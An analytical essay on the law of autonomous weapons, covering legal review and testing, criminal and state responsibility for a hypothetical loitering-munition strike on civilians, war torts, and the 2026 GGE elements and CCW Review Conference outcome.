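Test results apply to the version of a weapon that was tested. Engineers can train a machine-learning system beforehand and keep it fixed during use, so that the weapon in the field runs the software they tested. If the system continues learning after deployment, even thousands of successful trials may be poor evidence of how it will behave later.

The ICRC holds that a state must conduct a new legal review whenever a change, including one caused by machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, draws on reviews of cyber weapons, which also change frequently, to consider when learning systems should trigger a review. Requiring a full review after every minor correction could discourage engineers from fixing faults. But a small change to the code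 can have a large effect on which trucks the weapon identifies as targets, so the size of an update is a poor guide to whether it needs a review. A practical approach would be to repeat a standard set of target-recognition tests after every update, and to start a new legal review if the results change materially or the army wants to use the weapon in a new way.

The ICRC is more sceptical of weapons that change during an attack, and of complex swarms in which the machines together behave in ways none was individually programmed to. Users could predict the effects of such swarms only as a range of probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could then direct or limit an attack as IHL requires. It concludes that such machine-learning weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. The lack of a test record is a stronger objection than the reliance on probability. Artillery shells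 also scatter, but gunners know roughly where they will fall from long testing of the same gun, while a system that alters its own behaviour has no comparable record.

Even if its software stays the same, a weapon may become less reliable when conditions change. A target profile learned from summer images may perform badly in snow. An enemy also has reason to seek out conditions in which the weapon fails, for example by moving soldiers in civilian trucks or placing decoys beside a busy road. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Predicting performance from test statistics assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, and an opponent can deliberately make them different.

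### Secrecy and the missing threshold

Outsiders can rarely check these assessments. Armies have good reasons to conceal exactly when a weapon fails, because an enemy could use the information to defeat the weapon. Companies may also treat their data and software as trade secrets. Human Rights Watch says that the licensing and contracting of military AI, and the role of private developers, hinder transparency and accountability. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial restrictions.

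A government could keep an autonomous weapon's weaknesses secret and still publish how many trials it ran, what kinds of conditions they covered, whether operators took part, and which of the people involved were independent of the manufacturer. It could also give the full results to a cleared reviewer outside the procurement programme. Without a check of this kind, the only people judging whether the weapon is safe enough may be those who want to field it.

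States have also not agreed on how safe these weapons must be. The December 2025 draft set no numerical limit on errors. According to the ICRC, the draft that states were considering in August 2026 required the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", which leaves each state to decide what is adequate.

A single number for all attacks would make little sense, just as it would for the certainty needed to verify a target, because the danger to civilians and the military advantage vary too much between attacks.

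Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether using an autonomous weapon would be at least as reliably lawful as using a non-autonomous one for the same purpose. This test is a useful minimum because it requires an army to compare the weapon with a real alternative. Passing it is not sufficient, because both options might be unlawful in the circumstances, and matching the performance of a badly trained crew would be a low standard.

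Engineers must choose numerical thresholds even though states have not set any. Suppose a stricter setting on the busy road reduced false matches from 1% to 0.1%, but also reduced detection of military vehicles from 95% to 70%. The weapon would make seven correct matches and one wrong one, instead of 9.5 correct and 10 wrong. Whoever chooses the setting decides how much danger to civilians the army will accept to detect two or three more military vehicles. A commander and a legal adviser should make that choice for each mission and record their reasons, because a factory default cannot reflect who is using the road.

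## Who is responsible if the operator did not know or could not act?

Suppose a commander approves a six-hour mission in which a loitering munition will search a valley road for armoured vehicles. The operator activates it at 12.00, and the radio link fails at 14.00. The last video showed an empty road, so the operator believes the area is clear and waits for the link to return. The munition keeps searching without a link, as its developer designed it to do. At 15.30 it misclassifies a minibus as an armoured vehicle and kills eight civilians.

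The operator did not know about the minibus and could not have stopped the strike. A criminal court may be unable to convict anyone, because prosecutors have to prove what a particular person intended or knew. The state may still owe compensation, since it can break IHL without any of its soldiers committing a crime.

### What a war crimes court has to prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals, not states or companies. Article 8 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* lists the war crimes the ICC can try, including attacking civilians and launching a clearly disproportionate attack.

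To convict someone of attacking civilians under Article 8(2)(b)(i), the prosecution must prove that the accused directed an attack at civilians who were taking no direct part in hostilities and intended them to be its object. Aiming at an armoured vehicle but hitting a minibus does not meet these requirements.

Under Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, a person who launches a disproportionate attack must have known that it would cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. Additional Protocol I's proportionality rule has a lower threshold, so an attack can break it without being a crime under the Statute. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps judges interpret the Statute, adds that the accused must have made the value judgement about excessiveness. The Statute's separate list of crimes for civil wars includes attacking civilians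 but not launching a disproportionate attack.

Article 30 sets intent and knowledge as the general mental element. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge because of it. The article does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable.

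### The operator

The operator believed the road was empty, so both charges fail. Prosecutors might instead argue that the operator committed a crime by failing to stop the attack. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that this is difficult because the treaties define unlawful attacks as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack, and because neither treaty makes breaching the duty to take precautions a crime in itself.

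Most national legal systems accept that a person can commit a crime by omission if they had a legal duty to act. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches (the Protocol's most serious violations) that result from a failure to act. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions. Its drafters deleted a provision on them, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies.

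Even where an omission can be a crime, the accused must have been able to act. The operator in this case could not, because the link had failed. The case would be different if the operator had seen minibuses on the road at 13.50, while the abort command still worked, and had done nothing. The operator would then have had a duty to act and the means to do so, and could no longer claim to have believed the road was clear.

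An innocent operator may still be blamed. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites research on aviation accidents in which pilots remained the focus of responsibility although automated systems had taken over more of the flying. The operator is an obvious suspect as the last person known to have handled the munition, even though others chose the six-hour search and how the munition would behave if it lost its link.

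### The commander

Command responsibility looks promising because it can cover commanders who did not know about a crime. Under Article 28 of the ICC's Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

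But Article 28 requires that someone under the commander committed a crime. The operator did not commit one, and the munition cannot, because it has no intentions. Crootof (2016) adds in *War Torts*, a law article on accountability for autonomous weapons, that a commander cannot punish a weapon and may be unable to prevent its unforeseeable actions, so "effective control" does not fit either. Article 28 would be relevant if the operator had deliberately let the munition attack minibuses and the commander had ignored signs of this.

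Prosecutors would do better to examine the commander's decision to approve the mission. The result depends largely on what the commander was thinking at 12.00 and which law the court applies. Additional Protocol I requires certain grave breaches to be "wilful". Crootof cites the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which interprets "wilful" to include recklessness, where a person accepts that a result is possible without being certain of it.

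| The commander's state of mind at 12.00 | Charge of attacking civilians under the Rome Statute | Charge of attacking civilians under Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain that the munition would strike civilians | Possible | Possible |
| Aware that it might, and willing to accept that | Doubtful | Possible |
| Never considered civilian traffic, but should have | Fails | Fails, though the army could impose discipline |
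| Checked carefully and reasonably expected no civilians | Fails | Fails |

Whether commanders are liable for risks they knowingly accept is disputed. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC declined in *Katanga* to extend liability to people who foresee a harmful outcome and accept the risk. Bo notes that lawyers still disagree about whether the Rome Statute excludes liability for all such risk-taking.

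Neither treaty makes it a separate crime to attack without distinguishing between civilians and military objectives, which is another obstacle for prosecutors. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, and the ICC did the same in *Ntaganda*. Bo points out that an indiscriminate attack involves a failure to aim properly, while an attack on civilians involves an intention to hit them. The commander's conduct in this case is much closer to an indiscriminate attack.

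Lowering the standard to recklessness would not solve everything either. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an earlier article by Bo, who found that most cases of people working with these machines would not meet even that standard. Recklessness requires knowingly accepting a risk, and people who trust the software may never become aware of the risk.

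### The developer

A developer who deliberately programmed the munition to attack civilians could be prosecuted like anyone else who planned such an attack. Designing it to keep searching after losing its link is different, because an army may want that feature for lawful attacks under jamming. Under the Statute, people who assist a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it are liable, but in this case there may be no crime.

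Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the munition often mistook minibuses for armoured vehicles, and the developer hid the results. The developer might be badly at fault even if the commander was blameless. A court would still have to decide whether the developer's conduct caused the deaths, even though years had passed and other people had chosen the road and the duration. Bo expects this to depend on what the developer could foresee, and warns that opaque software may make the question impossible to answer.

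Some lawyers would assign responsibility to the officials between developer and commander. Geoffrey Corn proposes "procurement responsibility", under which officials who acquire a weapon would answer for foreseeable failures in its review. Crootof objects that this amounts to punishing negligence as a war crime. Manufacturers could also face civil claims, but Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the individuals involved.

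### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a broad conclusion from such cases in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. As Crootof summarises the argument, nobody can ethically bear liability for what an autonomous system does, so nobody should develop or use such systems. The argument needs two claims:

- It is unjust to punish people for a machine's independent and unpredictable actions.
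- It is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.

Crootof accepts the first claim in cases where nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, but rejects the conclusion. The legality of a weapon has never depended on whether someone can be held accountable for each violation resulting from its use.

Bo traces the responsibility gap to two specific problems. The operator's role is shrinking to supervision, while criminal law mostly punishes acts rather than omissions. The law also poorly covers the likely errors, which are indiscriminate attacks and risk-taking. Legislators could fix both problems without banning the weapons.

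The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that the gap already exists. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who fired it is not a criminal, and neither is a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. Heller thinks the gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one. Bo answers that nobody has good enough statistics on human targeting errors to make this comparison, and that armies often use the word "mistake" for failures they could have prevented. In a long chain of planners, analysts and operators, everyone can believe that someone else was at fault.

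Heller is right that an honest mistake should not become a crime just because the weapon was autonomous. But the comparison with a malfunctioning missile doesn't fit the minibus case very well. The munition was designed to keep searching without a link, and the commander could have taken that into account.

This is also the main weakness in Sparrow's argument. Activating the weapon is a human act, and a court can judge it on what the commander knew at 12.00 without claiming that anyone chose the minibus as a target at 15.30. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States similarly argues in the GGE that commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems remain accountable. But a conviction would still require intent or knowledge, even if these people remain accountable.

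Judging commanders on their decision to activate the weapon therefore closes only part of the responsibility gap. It would hold responsible a commander who sent the munition over a busy road without caring who was on it, but not a careful commander who used a well-tested munition on a road that everyone had good reason to think was closed. Punishing the careful commander would be unjust, although the eight families would have lost just as much.

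### Can ignorance be culpable?

Suppose the commander approved the six hours knowing that hills blocked the radio signal along most of the valley, that the munition would continue without a signal, and that local people used the road in the afternoon. At 15.30 nobody knew about the minibus, but only because the commander had chosen a weapon that nobody could follow or stop.

That ignorance is culpable in the ordinary sense, and it probably also involves a breach of IHL, at least on the ICRC's view that commanders must assess every possible strike in advance. A commander who expects to go hours without situational understanding has more reason to make that assessment carefully, and to shorten the mission if the assessment is uncertain.

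Convicting the commander under the Rome Statute would be harder. Its drafters wrote "should have known" into Article 28, so they knew how to punish ignorance. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* uses the same words for misusing a flag of truce, but not for attacking civilians. Prosecutors might cite Article 31, which denies the defence of intoxication to people who got drunk voluntarily while disregarding the risk that they would commit a crime. A commander who chooses to be unable to see is in a somewhat similar position. But Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

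The probability of harm could matter more than the reason for the ignorance. If staff had told the commander that the mission was 99% likely to end in a strike on civilians, the commander could hardly deny knowing that this would happen in the ordinary course of events. At 40%, going ahead looks reckless, which may not be enough for an ICC conviction. At 2%, it might be neither knowing nor reckless, if the commander had taken every feasible precaution and the target was important.

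National law can go further. Crootof notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands recognize war crimes committed through negligence, and that American military law punishes some killings through culpable negligence. According to the ICRC's commentary, failing to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary sanctions.

Crootof opposes making negligence an international war crime, because fatal accidents are so common in war that every commander might become a criminal. That is a good reason not to punish every oversight, but it is less persuasive against an offence limited to commanders who recklessly send a weapon they know nobody can monitor or stop into an area where they foresee civilians. Jens David Ohlin, another lawyer whom Crootof cites, suggests grading the offences so that a reckless attacker would not carry the same guilt as one who meant to kill civilians.

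### The state

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Here, the attack is easy to attribute to the state because its armed forces launched the munition. The families' government could argue that the army failed to take a feasible precaution, such as making the munition stop searching after losing its link. It would not have to prove that anyone meant to kill civilians.

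State responsibility also suits failures spread across an organisation. Suppose the engineers knew that the link often failed in valleys, an intelligence officer knew that minibuses ran after 15.00, and the commander knew neither. The army as a whole had enough information to foresee the deaths, although no individual did. SIPRI (2022) describes state responsibility as collective and says it takes account of the many people who carry out IHL obligations at different stages. It also warns that it may be difficult in practice to establish which of them breached an obligation and when.

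A state is responsible only if there was a breach, and states disagree about whether accidents count. SIPRI quotes the American view that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland maintains that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm even when a malfunction caused them. Some experts would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. By that standard, an unforeseeable fault in the munition might excuse the state, but a lost communications link probably would not if it happened in a valley where links were known to fail.

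If there was a breach, the state must make full reparation, which can include restoring what was lost, paying compensation and apologising. This duty can be hard to enforce because the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, needs their consent. When Crootof wrote in 2016, only 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them.

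### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can seek compensation. Crootof proposes recognising "war torts", serious violations of IHL for which states would have to pay whether or not anyone had committed a war crime. For autonomous weapons, liability would be strict, so claimants would not have to prove that the commander or developer had been careless. The state could defend itself by proving that a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

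Strict liability would encourage a state to use these weapons less often as well as more carefully. Under a negligence rule, a state that took reasonable care would pay nothing, however many missions it flew. Suppose each mission had a 2% chance of killing civilians. A commander approving one mission could reasonably expect no civilian deaths, but a state that approved 200 independent missions would have a 98% chance of at least one strike that killed civilians. The state can foresee the need for compensation better than any of its commanders can, and can set money aside for it.

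Paying without admitting guilt has some precedent. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to settle Iran's claim over Flight 655, which a human crew had shot down, but never admitted fault. American forces also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Crootof thinks states might accept responsibility more readily if doing so did not label them as criminals.

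If a war tort must be a violation of IHL, however, the families might get nothing when a careful army causes a lawful accident, which is when strict liability would help them most. In a later article with the same main title, *War Torts* (2022), Crootof notes that no entity is liable for lawful but unintended harm in war. Closing this gap would require states to agree to pay for some lawful attacks. Crootof's 2016 article suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims, but a state that expects to use many autonomous weapons has little incentive to join. A rich state might also treat the payments as a cheap alternative to fixing its munitions, so compensation should not replace investigation.

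### What it would take to prove a case

Investigators of the minibus strike would need records from everyone involved, starting long before the link failed:

- **The commander's approval:** the traffic estimate, the legal advice, the reasons for allowing six hours, and any warnings about the link. These would help show which row of the table describes the commander.
- **The operator's station:** the recorded video, alerts and commands, with times. They would show whether the road really looked empty and whether the operator tried to abort.
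- **The munition:** its software version, settings, sensor images and the match that triggered the strike. Without these, investigators might not know whether it misread the minibus or followed a target profile that was too broad.
- **The developer and reviewers:** test results, fault reports and a record of who received them.

The munition's own record is the hardest to get, because it may not have survived the explosion and the munition could not transmit anything after 14.00. The failure that prevented the operator from intervening would also hide what happened in the last 90 minutes. An army could reduce this problem by using a recorder built to survive the blast. It could also keep an exact copy of the software and run it on reconstructed images of the road, though a reconstruction might miss the detail that caused the error.

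SIPRI suggests that digital logs and audits could make it easier to trace decisions to particular people, while opaque AI could make it harder. In a criminal trial, even complete logs can't prove that a commander read or understood a warning, only that it appeared on the commander's screen, so investigators would also need testimony and messages from the time. Someone outside the chain of command should receive a copy of the logs soon after the strike, because the people who hold the originals may be suspects.

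Courts have had little chance to decide who is responsible in these cases. Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems. Criminal cases about unlawful attacks are rare even when the weapons are conventional, so the lack of prosecutions does not show that these systems have been used lawfully.

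## What have states agreed about human control?

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted its set of elements, a non-binding list of possible contents for an instrument on autonomous weapons. States agreed by consensus that complying with the law in armed conflict requires "control and human judgement". They did not settle how closely a person must monitor a weapon after activating it.

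The following week, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told states that the work had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to the UN transcript. The draft became known as the rolling text because he kept revising it. UNODA (2026) lists versions from December 2025 and June 2026, followed by draft reports on 7 July and 3 September. Except for the definition of an autonomous weapon, the provisions quoted below come from drafts, and the adopted wording may differ.

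### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) analyses the adopted definition. Paragraph 25 of the report describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

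The United Nations transcript shows that, before the adoption, the chair put on record that the word "capable" governs the rest of the sentence. The weapon's main function and its designers' purpose do not matter, and the group considered proposals to take them into account but adopted none. A ship's gun designed to shoot down missiles would therefore count as an autonomous weapon if it could also select and hit a crewed aircraft by itself. A drone with both manual and autonomous modes seems to count even while a pilot is steering it. On this reading, investigators would not have to prove which mode was on before treating the drone as an autonomous weapon.

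A weapon still meets the definition if a commander sets its target profile, but apparently not if the commander assigns it a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves. On the road, "those five troop carriers" would be a specific group, while "any troop carrier on this road" would be a category from which the munition selects its own targets.

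This distinction may not last for the whole attack. If the munition loses track of the five carriers behind a hill and has to find them again in traffic, its software determines which vehicles belong to the group. The operator can then misread the scene as badly as with any autonomous weapon.

American policy makes a similar exception for weapons it calls semi-autonomous. But the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by what they are meant to do, while paragraph 25 classifies them by what they can do, so the same drone could be semi-autonomous under the directive and a lethal autonomous weapon under paragraph 25. The directive also says weapons should be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. American delegates proposed the same emphasis on judgement to the GGE in March. Sari (2026) cites the directive's version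 of 25 January 2023. The directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can revise it without other governments' consent.

Sari's main criticism of paragraph 25 is about the phrase "operating together". The June draft had required components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station whose data is useful to a missile battery but not needed for firing. The chair said the new words meant the same. Sari doubts this, because in a military network one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and a third system may strike, and these roles can change from attack to attack. Anything able to contribute might then count as part of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review. Reviewing so broadly makes some sense, since bad data from a distant sensor can mislead an operator as easily as a fault in the munition can, but armies would have a very long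 list of equipment to review.

### Control over the weapon or over its effects?

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the final week the chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead, and later used those words to present the adopted report. Israel had objected to the old phrase because it could suggest human control while the weapon operates, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel held that people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls an army may need. For example, a software boundary can keep a munition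 inside its search area without anyone watching.

The term "context-appropriate" disappeared with the old phrase. States could have used it to justify very little control, but critics could also have used it to demand more control over weapons used on a public road than on the open sea. Canada wanted to keep the idea, since the right amount of control depends on the circumstances. The chair's suggestions that week covered context in a separate paragraph on factors to consider when exercising judgement.

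Neither phrase includes the word "meaningful", which campaigners and many governments had wanted for more than a decade. A side event on 1 September was advertised as being about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Delegations continued to argue about what the word had stood for, especially what people must be able to do after activating a weapon. One proposal was that they "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the weapon. This would have addressed late intervention more directly than anything in the December draft. Singapore objected that the proposal implied constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

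Singapore is right about air defence, but a munition that circles over a road for an hour gives its operator more time. The ICRC's approach can cover both cases. Its delegate said that IHL does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself, and that Switzerland, Ireland and France had made the same point. People must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. A ship's crew might do this by restricting its gun to objects moving at missile speed. The circling munition's operator might also need live video and an abort command that works in time.

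If direct control is not always necessary, human control depends more on the practical measures. States disagreed about whether these are compulsory, which seems to be the central disagreement in the text. The ICRC considers all of them necessary, although the details will vary. Canada said that they were neither existing nor cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that expressions such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Limits set beforehand can replace live supervision only if setting them is compulsory. If both are optional, a commander could use neither and still claim to have complied.

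On the last evening, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. The delegate added that provisions worded with "must" reflect only the obligations each state already has, and that Turkey's acceptance of them did not mean it recognised them as settled customary law. The ICRC also derives the requirement for human control from existing law, so it and Turkey can agree that the requirement isn't new while disagreeing about what it requires. On Turkey's reading, a state outside Additional Protocol I might accept the whole set of elements without changing what its armed forces do.

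### Foreseeing what the weapon will do

In the December draft of the GGE on LAWS, the provision closest to an operator's loss of situational understanding prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. This could forbid launching a munition over a busy road even if launching the same munition over empty desert would be lawful. States had removed a very similar sentence from their 2023 report. In August the ICRC (2026) urged them to keep the prohibitions in the July draft, particularly the one on use in paragraph 32. On the last evening Turkey listed paragraph 32 among those worded with "must", so a rule of this kind probably survived.

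The prohibition concerns what users can foresee. Singapore stressed that the legal standard does not require perfect prediction, and Canada saw value in adding the word "reasonably". This standard is fair to commanders, but the December draft does not explicitly require current information about the people and vehicles in the search area. If the operator's video froze after launch, the army could still argue that it had properly anticipated the effects when it activated the weapon.

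The December draft listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, to keep the effects foreseeable and the situation easier to follow. However, the measures set no maximum area or time, as the ICRC noted, and do not clearly rule out letting a weapon operate for an hour over a public road.

Under the December draft, the weapon must also remain as the user assessed it, so it could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. The chair later replaced such words with "material", considering terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, but engineers could also dispute the meaning of "material". Turkey added that the provision allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised. If those parameters are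 broad, a munition could avoid air defences by flying over a village at the far end of its search area without modifying its parameters. The provision helps the operator understand the weapon's task, but does not help them notice changes in traffic.

The December draft would have required states to ensure that people understood the weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. The revised draft of 3 September required only that these *can* be understood, because the chair thought it difficult to ensure that people actually understood them, according to another United Nations transcript. An army could meet the weaker requirement with a clear manual, even if its operators had not understood it.

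### Stopping the weapon in time

The December draft addressed late intervention in one measure, under which states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

The words "and/or" would allow an army to fit a timer that disarms the munition after an hour and provide no abort command. The timer would not have saved the families on the road. An army that did provide an abort command would still have to decide what "timely" means. The operator in the road attack could have deactivated the munition in time while it was searching, but not once it had begun to dive. A more useful provision would require the army either to provide an abort command that takes effect while the weapon can still break off its attack, or to show why the attack would be lawful without one.

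The measure also covers only the ability to deactivate the weapon. It does not require an operator to be watching, and it sets no limit on how many munitions one operator supervises. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), from the German parliament's research service, separates these issues more clearly. It treats monitoring and effective means of intervention as criteria for human control, alongside understanding of the system, predictability and responsibility, and discusses weapons that have lost their data link as a special case.

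### Duties before and after an attack

Other provisions in the December draft apply mostly before anyone activates the weapon, or after something has gone wrong.

| Provision in the December draft | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews, including after modifications with a significant impact on targeting or effects | Both, if reviewers examine what users can foresee and whether they can stop the weapon | Each state decides what is acceptable |
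| Testing and evaluation, with realistic simulations | Both, if the tests include operators and link delays | How many errors are too many |
| Training, guidance and instructions | Mainly loss of understanding | How to show that the training worked |
| Measures against automation bias | Loss of understanding | Which measures, since states need act only "as much as possible" |
| Understandable interfaces between people and the weapon | Both, if the display shows when the last chance to abort will pass | What information the display must contain |
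| Responsibility, accountability and investigation of incidents | Neither directly, though they give commanders a reason to prevent both | Who answers when no individual knew enough |

Most of these were things states "should" do. The provision on legal reviews may have been strengthened to "must" by September, since Turkey listed it among the provisions using that word. But the chair had also amended it to allow for differing national obligations, and Turkey understood it to require only the reviews that each state was already obliged to conduct.

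The companies that develop autonomous capabilities decide much of what an operator can see and how quickly an abort command works. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, found that the 2026 report places few direct obligations on these companies. They recommend continuous legal review of materially modified systems and stronger technical standards. A standard could, for example, specify the longest acceptable delay between an operator pressing the abort button and the weapon breaking off its attack.

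### What states removed from the text

The largest deletion the chair announced on 3 September was a paragraph that had little to do with operators. In its December wording, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for training and countermeasures. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. The chair suggested that states might return to the paragraph in negotiations on an instrument. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to cover the risks of transferring these weapons, including their diversion to other users.

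The limit on the number of engagements matters more for operators. It was in the December draft but had been removed by the final week, when the ICRC supported calls from Portugal, Ireland and Egypt to restore it. Some delegations evidently thought that a limit on the scale of an operation already covered it. The ICRC replied that the specific words gave useful, concrete guidance. The ICRC has the better case, because an army could consider a one-hour operation over a short stretch of road small in scale and still let a weapon with a faulty target profile strike ten times.

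An earlier version of the rolling text limited autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a limit that would have prevented the strike on the bus. The December version had only a looser limit, to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. In the final week the ICRC asked for the earlier limit to be restored, because other objects are more likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. Restoring it would restrict armed forces considerably, since they could not set an autonomous weapon to look for a requisitioned truck even when soldiers were inside it.

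States also narrowed the body of law against which they would judge human control. In December the wording was "international law, in particular IHL", and Panama and Bangladesh wanted to keep a broad reference so that human rights law and other rules would count where they applied. Israel wanted the paragraph on use to mention only IHL, to avoid adding obligations from other bodies of law. The United States suggested wording close to the Convention's preamble, and the chair described the adopted requirement as compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. This probably changes little for an operator in a war, because that law includes the rules on attack.

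States probably deleted or merged at least two more paragraphs on the last day. On 3 September the elements ran to at least paragraph 47, but the next evening Turkey cited paragraph 46 as part of the recommendations that follow them. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

Supporters of a treaty accepted the result because they feared getting nothing. Switzerland had called the 3 September draft a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. The United Kingdom was more positive and found the revised draft clearer and more concise. Even after the cuts, the text went beyond the 2023 report, which had not explained what control meant.

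### Should the elements become a treaty?

Austria wanted negotiations to start immediately. It argued that more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes, and that many differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The text's many undefined words support this argument. For example, two armies could both promise "timely" deactivation, even if one meant within two seconds and the other by the end of the mission. But a treaty would help only if states agreed on more precise terms, which they had failed to do in the GGE.

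The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the rest. In its summary for the final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended adding the ban on targeting people and limiting targets to military objectives by nature. With both rules, operators would no longer have to make some of the hardest judgements, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. Human Rights Watch is also concerned about gaps in individual accountability.

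The United States objects partly to international regulation itself. In 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, after supporting a similar one the year before. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the 2025 resolution. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation said that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance. The resolution covered much more than autonomous weapons, but it mainly provided for further discussion, so the United States would presumably object more strongly to a binding protocol. In the GGE, American delegates have also relied on existing law.

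Russia relies on existing law too. After the September adoption, it supported a new mandate for the GGE, but as a forum for discussions. Turkey said the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. In its statement, China welcomed the report and the continued development of rules within the Convention, and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the outcome should be binding.

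### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Before the final GGE session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that the number of states in favour of a binding instrument had reached 98.

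*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of what followed, and is openly critical of the outcome. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Early in the week, a clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".

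Supporters of a treaty then made several concessions. On Friday the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. During the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2.00 on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and it left the instrument's legal force undecided. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3.30 the text no longer included either, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

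Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold and Jurist both also hold the United States responsible. The evidence against Russia is more specific because Løvold links Russia to the words that disappeared at the end, while the American role appears mainly as a general effort to weaken the text.

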